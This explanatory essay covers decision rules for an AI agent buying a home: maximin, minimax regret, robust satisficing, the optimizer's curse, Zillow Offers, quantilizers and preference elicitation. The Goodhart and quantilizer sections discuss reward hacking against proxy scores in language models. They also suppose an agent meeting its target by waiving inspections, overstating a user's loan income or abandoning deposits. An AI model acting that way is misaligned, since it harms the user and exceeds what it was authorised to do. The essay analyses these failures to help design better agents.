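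An agent's choice can imply probabilities even if the agent refuses to state them. Suppose a decision procedure isn't the best one for any set of probabilities, even as a limiting case. Wald (1950) proved in *Statistical Decision Functions* that, under quite general conditions, some other procedure then does at least as well in every circumstance and better in at least one. So if an agent's choice is sensible, some set of odds would justify it. Recommending B to a user who cares only about expected money means acting as if the chance of trouble were between 38 and 80 percent. The theorem doesn't show which odds are right, but the user can ask whether the implied ones are believable.

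### Maximin

Maximin doesn't use probabilities. It selects the option with the least bad worst outcome. The worst outcomes are −80 for home A, −20 for B, −10 for C and 0 for renting, so under maximin the user keeps renting. Simon's strict version of satisficing leads to the same choice if the user insists on never losing money, because only renting meets that requirement.

Wald developed the maximin rule for statistics, where it minimizes the largest expected loss, and thought it generally reasonable when nobody knows the probabilities. He also showed that its choice is usually the best one for the least favorable probabilities. In the example, maximin picks the option that would be best if the user were certain to move early.

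The obvious objection to maximin is that it is far too cautious, since the agent would advise renting even if the chance of trouble were one in a million. Savage thought the rule "utterly untenable for statistics" and gave the example of a person who suspects that a ladder is defective. Buying a new ladder lowers the person's utility by 1. Using the old one raises it by 1 if the ladder is sound and lowers it by 10 if it isn't. Someone who follows maximin buys a new ladder no matter how many tests the old one passes, because the worst case is still a fall. Similarly, a home inspection that ruled out any defect wouldn't change the agent's advice, because the user might still have to move.

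Maximin's choice also depends on which disasters the agent lists. Suppose the agent adds a fourth possibility, that the landlord sells the building and moving to another rental costs the user $15,000. If owning a home works out well in that case, the worst outcome of renting is now −15, and maximin selects home C. It does so even if the sale is very unlikely, because the rule ignores probabilities.

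Defenders of maximin can defend it as a way to exclude ruinous options. Schwartz and colleagues describe it as a kind of insurance against disasters, and a user who could never recover from losing $80,000 has good reason to rule out home A. But this argument doesn't justify looking only at the worst case when one option risks a loss of 10 but gains 40 four times out of five, and the other has no possible loss.

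### Minimax regret

Minimax regret also uses no probabilities, but it compares each option with the best one in the same circumstances. The best option is home A (120) if all goes well, renting (0) if the user must move early, and home C (20) if a defect appears. The table gives the regret for each option, and the last column shows what happens when another home comes on the market.

| Option | All goes well | Early move | Defect | Largest regret | Largest regret with home D for sale |
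|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home A | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Home B | 40 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 120 |
| Home C | 80 | 10 | 0 | 80 | 160 |
| Keep renting | 120 | 0 | 20 | 120 | 200 |

With the original options, the rule selects B. It counts missed gains as losses, so it ranks renting last and avoids maximin's excessive caution.

Savage usually gets the credit for this rule, though he called the quantity "loss" because he found "regret" too "charged with emotion". He defended the rule modestly, arguing that if a friend with inside information urges you to take another option, and the largest regret of your own choice is small, you can reply that you know the most you can lose by your choice and that the friend can't say the same. The argument works best when that largest regret is small compared with what is at stake elsewhere. In the example it is $40,000, which is half the figure for A or C but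 not trivial.

Savage also knew that minimax regret could lead to odd choices. He imagined an even-money bet, in the 1950s, that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Under minimax regret, a person would flip a coin to decide whether to take the bet, although almost anyone at the time would have bet on the engines. Savage's version of the rule includes this kind of randomizing. For the two homes, the agent would pick A with a probability of one in five and B otherwise, which lowers the largest average regret from 40 to 32. Few users would want a home chosen by lottery, and they could still face the full regret of whichever home they got.

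A deeper objection involves home D, a half-collapsed house on a large plot. It gains 200 if all goes well and loses 200 in either of the other cases. Minimax regret rejects D, whose largest regret is 220. But D raises the best possible result when all goes well from 120 to 200, so B now falls short by as much as 120 and A by only 80. The rule switches from B to A because of a house it doesn't recommend. Since it ignores the odds, the switch happens even if trouble is almost certain and D is a hopeless long shot. Any listing that could gain more than 160 would have the same effect. (At the original odds D isn't hopeless. Its expected gain is 120, more than that of any other home, though it could leave the user with $100,000 deep in debt.)

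The insurance example showed the same weakness in rules that penalize felt regret. Herman Chernoff raised it against minimax regret, and Savage compared it to telling a butcher you'll have duck rather than chicken now that you know there is goose. Savage replied that nobody claims minimax regret finds the best option. He considered it a rule of thumb for cases where personal probabilities are too vague to use. He also thought the switch was less strange in a group whose members disagree about the odds. A banquet committee about to order chicken might well compromise on duck on learning there is goose, and a couple choosing a home might do something similar.

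Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, takes a more positive view. Economists usually require that an option nobody chooses should not affect the choice among the others. Stoye treats violations of this requirement as evidence that the person doesn't know the odds, rather than as plain mistakes. That may describe a person's behavior well, but it is less reassuring in an agent, because sellers decide which homes are on the list. An agent can limit the damage by first removing any home that could leave the user with an unacceptable loss, but that means using a second rule to make part of the choice.

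Savage himself lost faith in the approach. In the preface to the 1972 edition, he lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics. They are still used for other purposes. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) applies both maximin and minimax regret to uncertainty about what the user wants.

### The average of the worst cases

Investment managers often want a risk measure between the average of all outcomes and the single worst one. A common choice is value-at-risk, the loss that an investment will stay within with a given probability, such as 80 percent. It doesn't reflect how large the losses could be in the remaining 20 percent of cases. Home A has an 80 percent chance of gaining 120, so by this measure it carries no risk, and that would still be true if its other outcomes were ten times worse.

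Conditional value-at-risk, the average result in the worst cases, corrects this. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended it to problems with a limited number of scenarios, like this one. They point out that it captures dangers that value-at-risk leaves out. It is also "coherent", meaning it meets several basic requirements for a measure of risk. One is that the measured risk of two investments combined never exceeds the sum of their separate risks.

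In the worst 20 percent of cases, home A loses 70 on average and B loses 5. Renting gives 0 and home C gains 5, so an agent that maximizes this average recommends C.

The 20 percent is arbitrary, however, and changing it can produce every answer on the list. If the agent averages over less than the worst 15 percent of cases, it recommends renting. It recommends C between 15 and 25 percent, B between 25 and just over 50 percent, and A above that. Few home buyers could choose this percentage with any confidence.

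It also needs the probabilities of rare events, which are the hardest to estimate. If the chance of a defect is 5 percent instead of 10, and the chance that all goes well rises by the same 5 points, the worst 20 percent of cases includes some good ones. Home B then averages 12.5 across those cases and Home C only 10, so a small correction to the estimate changes the advice.

The rule also ignores everything outside the tail. An investment that always gained exactly 6 would beat home C, even though C gains 40 in four cases out of five. The tail average therefore seems better as a limit than as the goal. If the user can accept an average loss of up to $10,000 in the worst fifth of cases, home A is excluded, and the agent can choose B, the remaining home with the highest expected gain. A dollar limit is also easier for users to understand than a tail percentage, because they can compare it with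 their savings.

### Robust satisficing

Schwartz and colleagues propose a rule called robust satisficing. The user says what result would be good enough, and the agent picks the option that would still deliver it despite the largest errors in the agent's estimates. They think it is often better to ask which retirement investments will provide a million dollars under the widest range of conditions than to ask which have the highest expected value.

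Suppose the user needs an expected gain of at least 30. Home A meets that requirement if the chance of trouble is at most 47 percent, home B if it is at most 59 percent, and home C if it is at most 29 percent. The agent recommends B because it leaves the most room for error in the estimated odds, even though A has the highest expected gain at those odds.

This rule is less cautious than maximin, which picks the option that does best if the worst happens. It also works without estimates of probability. In the college example, Brown has three biologists in the student's field and Swarthmore has one, so if a professor leaves, the student at Brown still has somebody to study with.

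The rule is most convincing when expected values can't separate the finalists. Schwartz and colleagues cite the "principle of the flat maximum", that the best few options often differ by less than the uncertainty about them. If home A gained only 96 when all went well, its expected gain would be within $200 of B's, a difference far too small for any agent to estimate reliably. B would still be acceptable with up to a 59 percent chance of trouble, compared with 40 percent for A, which is a good reason to choose B.

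The main difficulty is deciding what gain counts as good enough. If the user needs 60 instead of 30, home B meets the target only if the chance of trouble is at most 24 percent, while A meets it up to 32 percent, so the agent recommends A. The recommendation changes to A at a required gain of about 48. A rule that sounds cautious thus recommends the riskiest home to a user who asks for a lot, because B barely meets the target even if nothing goes wrong. The user may have a real threshold, such as the money they need to repay a family loan. But if they just name a figure that sounds reasonable, their choice of figure may determine which home they buy.

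The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has criticized info-gap decision theory, which underlies this rule, in a series of papers and reviews. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) responds to the college article. It criticizes the theory for taking the "good enough" result as given, even though a higher standard always leaves less room for error and somebody has to decide how to trade one off against the other.

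The same review also criticizes info-gap theory for relying on a best estimate. The theory measures how far reality can move from that estimate before the result becomes unacceptable, so a poor estimate leads it to examine the wrong possibilities. Suppose a mortgage works out badly only if the user moves in the third year. If the agent's best guess is the third year, the loan has no robustness, even if that guess is hardly better than picking a year at random. An unsuitable loan could look very robust for the same reason. This matters little for the three homes, since more trouble always makes them worse and the agent can check every value of t from 0 to 100 percent. It would matter more in a purchase with many uncertain features.

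*A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* also argues that the theory is just a special case of Wald's maximin. This seems mathematically right, since the agent looks for the largest range of errors in which even the worst case is acceptable. But a special case can still give better advice than the general rule applied crudely. Here info-gap recommends B, while ordinary maximin recommends renting.

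*Tough enough?* (2022) asks whether robust satisficing is plausible only because people quietly assume some probabilities. The example suggests it often is. If the required gain is 30, Home B's advantage over A is that it still meets the requirement when the chance of trouble is between 47 and 59 percent. A user who is sure the chance is below 30 percent gets nothing from that extra protection and gives up a higher expected gain by choosing B. To know whether robustness is worth having, the agent needs at least a rough idea of which errors are likely.

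### Using a range of odds

An agent may know something about the odds without knowing them exactly. In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler worked out a rule for a person who considers more than one set of odds possible. The person calculates each option's expected utility under every set of odds they take seriously, then picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. The rule reduces to ordinary expected utility when only one set of odds is possible and to maximin when every set is.

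The rule explains a pattern that Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. When drawing red wins a prize, people usually prefer the first urn, and they usually still prefer it when black wins instead. No single probability of red in the second urn can justify both choices, but a person who assumes the worst plausible mix for each bet will make both. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a short list of conditions on preferences leads to exactly this rule. One condition is that a person who likes two gambles equally should like a mixture of them at least as much, because mixing hedges against unknown odds.

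Suppose the agent thinks the chance of trouble is somewhere between 10 and 40 percent. For a user who cares only about expected money, the lowest expected gain is 44 for home A, 46 for B and 26 for C, so the rule selects B. If the range ended at 30 percent, it would select A. Somebody still has to set a number, as with the other rules. But unlike a tail percentage, this number is a claim about the world, so the user can dispute it by saying that their job is secure or that they have moved four times in six years.

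The rule can still be too cautious within the range. At 40 percent, B is better than A by only 2, but at 10 percent it is worse by almost 30. Few people would give up $30,000 in one case to gain $2,000 in the other. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* pairs this rule with a stricter test, in which one option counts as better only if its expected utility is at least as high under every set of odds in the range. A and B both pass this test against C and renting, but neither passes it against the other. The agent can drop C and renting, then tell the user that the choice between A and B depends on whether the chance of trouble is above 38 percent.

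Calculating expected utility from the user's actual finances, and checking whether the recommendation changes across the plausible range of odds, seems a better use of the agent than applying any of these rules mechanically. For the user with $100,000, B beats C and renting throughout the range and loses to A only if the chance of trouble is below 14 percent. At 40 percent, A is worse for this user than not buying. The agent can recommend B without a more precise estimate of the odds. For the user with $500,000, the better choice between A and B changes at 32 percent, so discussing how likely they are to move may help more than another week of comparing houses.

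## Does choosing the highest-scoring option favour the agent's own mistakes?

The finalists are homes that the agent scored above hundreds of others, and every score contains some error. A home usually reaches the top of the list partly because it is good and partly because the agent overrated it. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are right on average.

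### Why the top score is too high

Suppose 10 homes are worth exactly the same to the user, and the agent values each one with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of $20,000. The highest of 10 such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the winning home looks about $31,000 better than it is. The gap grows to about $50,000 among 100 homes and $65,000 among 1,000. The agent's estimates are as accurate as before, but each additional home gives it another chance to make a large overestimate, so the problem gets worse when searching is easy.

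The gap between the top estimate and that option's true value is smaller when the options really differ. With three equally good options, the top estimate is too high by 0.85 of the standard deviation. If each option is better than the next by one standard deviation, the gap is 0.54 and the decision maker picks the best option 73 percent of the time. With steps of two standard deviations, the figures are 0.21 and 92 percent. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's correction (2007), which found that the gap shrinks more slowly than the original article had reported.

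How much of a winner's lead is real depends on the reliability of the scores:

reliability = spread² / (spread² + error²)

The spread is the standard deviation of the homes' true values. On average, the winner's true lead is its measured lead times the reliability, and the rest of the measured lead is error. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) uses the same split for language models that repeatedly adopt whichever change scored best. If the spread and the error are both $20,000, the reliability is one half. The table gives the results in thousands of dollars.

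| Homes compared | Overstatement if all are equally good | Winner's score above average if homes differ | Winner's true value above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31 | 44 | 22 |
| 100 | 50 | 71 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 65 | 92 | 46 |

Reading more listings makes the top score less reliable, but it also finds a better home. The optimizer's curse is therefore a poor reason to stop at listing 14. The curse does harm when somebody acts on the score itself, for example by offering $92,000 above the average price for a home worth $46,000 above it.

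Searching through more options doesn't help if their scores are unrelated to their quality. *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) compared ways of finding transformations for training image classifiers, using a quick test to score each candidate. In one setting, these scores had almost no correlation with the final results, and brute-force search over thousands of candidates had the highest average score of five methods but the lowest average final result. The methods also differed in other ways, so the number of candidates may not fully explain this outcome.

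### Correcting the scores

The standard repair is to pull each estimate toward the average, and to pull harder when the estimate is less reliable:

corrected score = average + reliability × (score − average)

Suppose homes in the area are worth an average of 500 to the user, with a spread of 20, both in thousands of dollars. One home scores 560, but its listing gives few details and the error is 30. Its reliability is 400/1,300, or about 0.31, so its corrected score is about 518. A second home scores 540 with an error of 10. Its reliability is 0.8 and its corrected score is 532, so the agent should prefer the second home.

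If all the scores have the same error, the correction never changes their order. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing among treatments tested in experiments, points out that regret depends only on which option the decision maker selects, not on its estimated value. But the correction can change whether the user should buy at all. Suppose the two best homes score 540 and 530, each with an error of 20, and each costs 525. The corrected scores are 520 and 515. Buying the first home looks like a gain of 15 by its raw score but a loss of 5 by its corrected score, so the user should wait. For the same reason, an agent that compares raw scores with a reservation value will stop its search too early.

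Unequal errors are probably normal, since some sellers post floor plans and repair records and others post only four photographs. Suppose the agent scores 400 homes from the same market by estimated value, with an error of $10,000 for 200 well-documented homes and $40,000 for 200 poorly documented ones. The top score will be about $61,000 above average in the first group and $123,000 above average in the second, so an agent that doesn't correct for the difference in error will nearly always choose from the second group. But the first group's top-scoring home is actually worth about $49,000 more than average, and the second group's only about $25,000 more. The user loses about $24,000 because the agent chose a home it knew less about. This also gives sellers of mediocre homes a reason to reveal as little as possible.

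To correct the scores, the agent needs the average and spread of the true values, and it can estimate both from the listings. Variances add, so if scores with an error of 30 have a standard deviation of 36, the true values have a standard deviation of √(36² − 30²), or about 20. Statisticians call this kind of method hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Smith and Winkler used it, and *The optimizer's curse* (2026) mentions another article, published a year after theirs, that did too.

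The result depends on choosing the right group of homes for comparison. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), from a team at Meta, simulated 10,000 experiments and kept only those with impressive results. The raw estimates for these were too high. The corrected ones were right on average however strict the selection was, provided the assumed average and spread were correct. In an earlier version, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warned that such corrections are sensitive to those assumptions, arguably more so after selection. In the example, suppose the home that scored 560 is on a street where homes are worth 540 on average, with the same spread. Its corrected score is then 546 instead of 518, which makes it the top choice.

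A developer should also check whether a language model's scores are already shifted toward the average, since correcting them again would make the agent undervalue good homes. Comparing a sample of scores with later appraisals would show how much correction the scores need.

### Zillow Offers

From 2018 to 2021 the property company Zillow bought homes directly, using an algorithm to set its cash offers, and resold them within months. Zillow Group (2021) announced the end of this service, Zillow Offers, on November 2, 2021. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for homes in the previous quarter than it now expected to sell them for, and it forecast up to $265 million in further losses. *Flip Flop* (Kiger, 2021) puts the combined losses at about $30,000 for each home in Zillow's inventory. Zillow had bought 9,680 homes that quarter and sold 3,032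 (Michigan Public, 2021).

Zillow blamed its forecasts. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that the business depended on predicting home prices three to six months ahead (Fortune, 2021), and told investors that the error rate had been "far more volatile than we thought possible" (Inman, 2021). Such an error affects most homes in a market at once. If prices across the market rise less than expected, a buyer loses money even on homes it ranked perfectly, and adjusting the homes' scores relative to one another doesn't help.

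Sellers who know more than the buyer cause a different loss, called adverse selection. Suppose a company offers exactly what its algorithm estimates a home is worth, and the algorithm's errors are normally distributed with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $20,000. Every owner knows what their home is worth and sells only if the offer is higher. The company then buys only homes it has overvalued, and overpays by about $16,000 on average. This happens even if the company considers only one home.

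Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, found signs of adverse selection in home sales from 2013 to 2018. Companies like Zillow Offers avoided the quarter of houses that were hardest to price from recorded features, and earned their lowest returns on the hard-to-price houses they did buy. Owners know about bad smells or noisy neighbors that an algorithm can easily miss. Adverse selection gets worse when homes sell quickly, because owners of good homes no longer need to accept a discount for a fast sale. In a simulated market where an ordinary sale took about 30 days, roughly 80 percent of the homes that a home-buying company judged good and bought were poor. Homes in much of the US sold about that fast in the summer of 2021.

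Buchak and colleagues do not speculate about exactly why Zillow kept expanding, but they note that its competitors seem to have cut their purchases late that year. One of the researchers, Amit Seru, told Kiger that Zillow had started buying unusual homes and had bid more for standard ones than its own model predicted. Bidding above the model's estimate is a business decision that better estimates would not have prevented. Zillow's losses therefore had several probable causes, and they show the danger of trusting automated valuations more clearly than they show the optimizer's curse.

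A user's agent is in a better position in some ways, because a family that plans to stay for ten years cares less about prices in six months and has time for an inspection. But the agent also starts from information the seller supplied, which *iBuyer vs Agent* (Zhang, Lu and Gui) identifies as the source of adverse selection in instant offers. Pulling scores toward the average corrects for random errors, but it doesn't help when a seller set a low price because the basement floods. When a home looks cheap for its features, the agent should find out why before recommending it. This should be less of a problem with cars, which are more alike and easier to price, as Buchak and colleagues observe in a later version of their paper.

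Competition between buyers adds another source of overpayment, called the winner's curse. The highest bidder for something of uncertain value is often the one who overestimated it most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, where the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids totalled $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8, the winning bid averaged $10.01. In experiments, groups of three or four bidders made some profit, while groups of six or seven lost money. Winning a home against six rivals is evidence that the agent's estimate was too high, so the agent has to allow for this before it bids.

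### When the score leaves something out

So far, the agent has used the right standard but misjudged how well a home meets it. The standard itself can also be wrong, because it leaves out something the user cares about or includes something they don't. Researchers who train AI systems call a score based on such a standard a proxy. They often cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

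*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a proxy that usually works can fail when an agent chooses the highest-scoring option. Its example is about a language model's answers, but the same numbers can describe homes. Suppose 49 percent of homes have a true quality of 90 for the user, 49 percent have 60, and 2 percent have 40. The agent's score gives a weight of 0.6 to true quality and 0.4 to the photographs, which rate 20, 30 and 100 for the three kinds of home. The scores are 62, 48 and 64. The agent ranks the first two kinds correctly, and they make up 98 percent of homes, but it gives the worst homes the highest score.

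The table gives the average result if the agent takes the top scorer from a random set of homes.

| Homes compared | Average score of the winner | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 74 |
| 4 | 61 | 84 |
| 10 | 62 | 81 |
| 100 | 64 | 47 |
| 400 | 64 | 40 |

With random errors, searching more always led to a better home on average. Here it helps only up to four homes and then leads to worse choices, because a larger set is more likely to include one of the houses with misleadingly high scores. The agent's own score keeps rising, so it doesn't show that the choices are getting worse.

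*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies this pattern in systems that generate several answers and keep the one that scores highest on a proxy for quality. Under fairly general conditions, the paper proves, true quality either moves in one direction as the number of answers grows or reverses exactly once. Quality can rise throughout, so a proxy doesn't always fail, but in the paper's tests it often rose and then fell. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same decline in 2023, both when choosing among answers and when training a model on the proxy.

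Hard optimization also tends to find unusual cases. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that such optimization pushes a model toward outputs that were rare in the data used to build the score. A converted church with no comparable sales nearby might be a wonderful home, but the agent's score for it deserves less trust than its score for a row house. Sellers can create such cases on purpose. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this "adversarial Goodhart", and the rewritten product descriptions in the shopping experiments were a mild example.

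Asking the user about missing preferences is the direct remedy, but no list of questions will cover them all. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to make agents optimize less.

### Quantilizers and the limits of "good enough"

Satisficing sets a standard for the result but doesn't limit how the agent reaches it. An agent told to get the user a home that rates at least 80 by June could waive the inspection, overstate the user's income on the loan application, or sign contracts for three homes and abandon two deposits. Any of these might meet the standard. In AI safety theory, the usual worry is that a satisficing agent might build a maximizing agent, since that can be a very effective way to reach a threshold.

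Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is meant to keep an agent from favouring its own mistakes. MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, describes the method in *New paper* (2015). The designer chooses a base distribution of actions, such as what people ordinarily do in this situation. The agent ranks those actions by expected utility and picks one at random from, say, the top 10 percent, with each action's chance proportional to how common it is. An action that people almost never take remains unlikely even if it has a very high score.

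Restricting the choice to the top tenth of actions makes each remaining action at most ten times as likely as before, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution. With the top hundredth, the limit is a hundred times. Taylor proved that no other method that guarantees the same limit gets a higher expected utility.

Applied to the example with the photographed houses, where the base distribution is a random home from the market, it gives these results:

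| Random choice from | Chance of a badly overrated home | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| All homes | 2% | 74 |
| Top 50% | 4% | 88 |
| Top 10% | 20% | 80 |
| Top 5% | 40% | 70 |
| Top 2% | 100% | 40 |

Choosing at random from the top-scoring half gives a much better home than choosing the highest-scoring one. But a buyer who didn't know the homes' true quality wouldn't know to set the cutoff at 50 percent. *Embedded Agency* makes this objection, describing the cutoff as a knob that appears to improve performance while increasing the risk, until the method fails, perhaps suddenly. It also raises the question of where a trusted base distribution would come from.

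There is little evidence from working systems. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) tested quantilizing in a small grid world where one square displayed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and the good squares were worth 0.9. Standard learning agents could not overcome the false reward, but quantilizing helped. LessWrong's *Quantilization* still describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and a reply in Forethought's newsletter says that how to train one is an open problem.

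More recently, Khalaf and colleagues tested a related method on language models. The agent chose at random among its candidates, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, and the researchers adjusted how strongly the score counted. In one test, they made the proxy wrong only for the top 5 percent of 60,000 answers. With about 50 or more candidates, this method gave roughly 10 percent better true quality than always taking the highest score. To find the right setting, they needed a sample of answers with known true quality. A home-buying service would have to collect similar data from past buyers, probably years after they moved in.

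These methods also limit only the final choice. Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a system can exploit a flawed score through training and prompt revisions too. If a company has trained its agent for years on the ratings users give at closing, picking the home the agent ranks fourth instead of first won't remove what it learned from those ratings.

### Does this make sense for a single home?

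If the agent's errors are purely random, quantilizing makes the user worse off on average. Suppose the agent compares 400 homes, and the spread in their true values and the agent's typical error are both $20,000. The top-scoring home is worth about $42,000 more than the average home, while a random pick from the top 10 percent is worth about $25,000 more. Quantilizing would therefore lose the user about $17,000 on average to protect against a problem they don't have.

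If the score has a blind spot, the guarantee is still weak for somebody who buys once. In the example, picking from the top 10 percent leaves a 20 percent chance of a badly overrated home. Checking the finalists works better, provided an inspection or a visit can reveal the fault. About eight of the 400 homes are overrated in this way, all at the top of the list, so the agent might need nine inspections to reach a good one. At $500 each, nine inspections would cost $4,500, about 1 percent of the home's price. The agent will probably not need all nine, because it should give photographs less weight and rank the list again after two or three well-photographed houses fail in the same way.

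Taylor's idea is more useful for deciding how the agent buys than which home it picks. Very few buyers sign three contracts at once, so an agent that plans to do so should stop and ask the user first, however well the plan scores. The user can ban the dangerous steps they think of, and a check for unusual behavior may catch some that they missed. The check will also flag a few clever, harmless plans, such as an odd closing date that saves the user a month's rent, but then the user only has to answer a question.

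The case for choosing at random is stronger when one company's agent buys for thousands of people. If the agent sends everyone with similar wishes to the same house, its users bid against each other. If its score leaves out flood risk, they may all buy in the same valley. Choosing at random among homes with nearly equal corrected scores would reduce the bidding, and each user would still get a home that scores almost as well. But it would reduce the users' shared flood risk only if some of those homes were on higher ground.

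## What must the agent ask the user before it buys?

An agent can't weigh a preference that nobody has told it about, so it has to ask the user what matters to them. It must also ask separately for permission before it commits the user to a purchase. A user who tells the agent that a home is perfect may still want time to think before it makes an offer.

### Choosing when the user's priorities are vague

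Suppose three homes remain on the list, all at the same price. The agent has rated the commute and the space of each from 0 to 100, and combines the ratings with a weight w:

score = w × commute + (1 − w) × space

The user says that both matter, which the agent takes to mean a w between 0.3 and 0.7.

| Home | Commute | Space | Score if w = 0.3 | Score if w = 0.5 | Score if w = 0.7 | Largest loss |
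|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 30 | 48 | 60 | 72 | 24.5 |
| Q | 60 | 65 | 63.5 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 10.5 |
| R | 20 | 95 | 72.5 | 57.5 | 42.5 | 29.5 |

A home's largest loss is the most points it could fall short of the best home, across all weights in that range. For example, if the agent picks P and the user mainly wants space, the user gets 48 points when R would have given 72.5. Q is the safest choice because it can fall short by at most 10.5 points.

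Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, proposed this method for programs that know a user's preferences only in part. Write U for all the preferences that fit the user's answers so far. The largest loss of a home x is then

max of u(y) − u(x), over every u in U and every home y on the list

and the program recommends the home for which this number is smallest. This is minimax regret again, applied to what the user might want instead of to events such as a hidden defect. The difference matters in practice, because a user can often clear up the uncertainty about their wishes in a few seconds.

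### A question worth asking

Now the agent asks whether w is above 0.5. If the user says yes, the agent can recommend P, which is at most 2.5 points worse than the best home. If the user says no, it can recommend R, which is at most 5 points worse. Q was a sensible compromise only while the agent didn't know whether w was above 0.5.

Few people know their own w, but most can choose between two homes. If a user prefers P to R, their w is above 0.48, and if they prefer R, it is below. The home they pick is at most 3.7 points worse than the best home, a slightly better guarantee than the question about 0.5 gives. Asking the user to compare Q with P or with R could leave a loss of more than 7 points.

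The agent should therefore show Q if it can show only one home, and P and R if it can show two. Viappiani and Boutilier found that, under very general conditions, the best set of options to recommend is also the best question to ask. Many shortlists probably don't make good questions. The three homes with the highest scores tend to be alike, and the agent learns little about what the user wants when the user chooses among similar homes.

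After the user chooses between P and R, the agent asks them to compare their choice with Q. These two answers are always enough to find the best of the three homes, even though the agent still doesn't know w exactly. If every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 is equally likely, the first answer raises the expected score by about 3.1 points and the second by only 0.5.

Boutilier and colleagues point out that users may lack both the ability and the patience to describe their preferences in full, and that a program rarely needs a full description. If P, Q and R all have gardens, the agent has no reason to ask how much a garden is worth. Boutilier and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the next question and found that asking only about preferences that affect the current recommendation or its strongest alternative worked much better than always asking about the most uncertain preference.

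### From simulated users to real ones

How much a buyer values one feature can depend on another. A second bathroom is worth more in a four-bedroom home than in a studio. In *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012, first published in 2007), Braziunas and Boutilier handled such cases by scoring small groups of features together. They simulated users choosing a rental car from 61 billion possible configurations and an apartment from a database of 186 apartments.

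Some of the questions asked the user to compare two partial descriptions. Others asked whether the user would prefer a particular version of something for certain or a gamble between its best and worst versions. Gambles are harder to answer, and the answers also depend on the user's attitude to risk. On the car problem, five of the six questioning strategies cut the largest possible loss from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. The sixth used only comparisons and did less well overall, though comparisons were very effective for the first ten questions or so. Forty questions would be far too many for a weekend rental, but people applying for a mortgage already answer more than that.

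The method has also been tested on people, who, unlike simulated users, can get tired and contradict themselves. *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2010) describes a study in which 40 users tried a program that helps students find rental housing. Boutilier's slides *Preference Elicitation with Subjective Features* (2009) summarize what appears to be the same study. Users found minimax regret understandable and reached near-optimal choices with less time and effort than searching a small database themselves. They accepted some types of question more readily than others. The results are encouraging, though the system's designers ran the study and a student rental is much easier to leave than a house.

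Sometimes the agent has to ask what the user means by a word. Boutilier gives the example of a "safe" car, which means airbags and stability control to one user and good brakes and tires to another. Here too, the agent may not need the whole definition. If no car that could count as safe would beat the current favorite, the agent can stop asking about safety.

A language model can ask about all this in conversation, but turning the answers into numerical weights for each feature is harder. *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* (Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff, 2026) tested a system in which a model interviewed simulated home seekers and then showed them up to 25 pairs of homes based on listings in Madrid. When the model set the weights itself after the interview, the finished system predicted which of two homes the user would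 prefer only 49 percent of the time, no better than chance. Accuracy was 61 percent when the model only ranked the features by importance and the software drew a range of possible weights from that ranking. But a fixed set of starting weights did almost as well, at 60.5 percent.

A small 2025 model simulated these users, and it wasn't always consistent, so real users and newer models might well produce better figures. Still, an agent shouldn't treat its impression from a chat as a measurement. It can test that impression by asking the user to choose between two real homes.

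### Ask, act or change the requirements

An agent doesn't need to ask a question if the answer wouldn't change its choice. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can tell when to ask. In its tasks, if no option meets the requirements, answers about preferences won't help, and the model should propose the smallest change to the requirements that makes an option available. If some options do meet them, the model should act when one is best under every preference that fits what it knows, and ask when none is.

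In one example, four people want to share an apartment with a rent of at most 7,000 and a commute of at most 18 minutes, but none of the four apartments qualifies. The agent could suggest raising the rent limit to 10,000 or the commute limit to 52 minutes. In another version, the requirements can be met, but the group hasn't said how to combine its members' wishes. Two of the methods the agent might use lead to the same apartment, while a third, which protects whoever likes the choice least, leads to a different one. The agent should ask which method the group wants, because nobody has authorized it to choose the apartment that most methods select. A couple buying a home may need to answer the same question.

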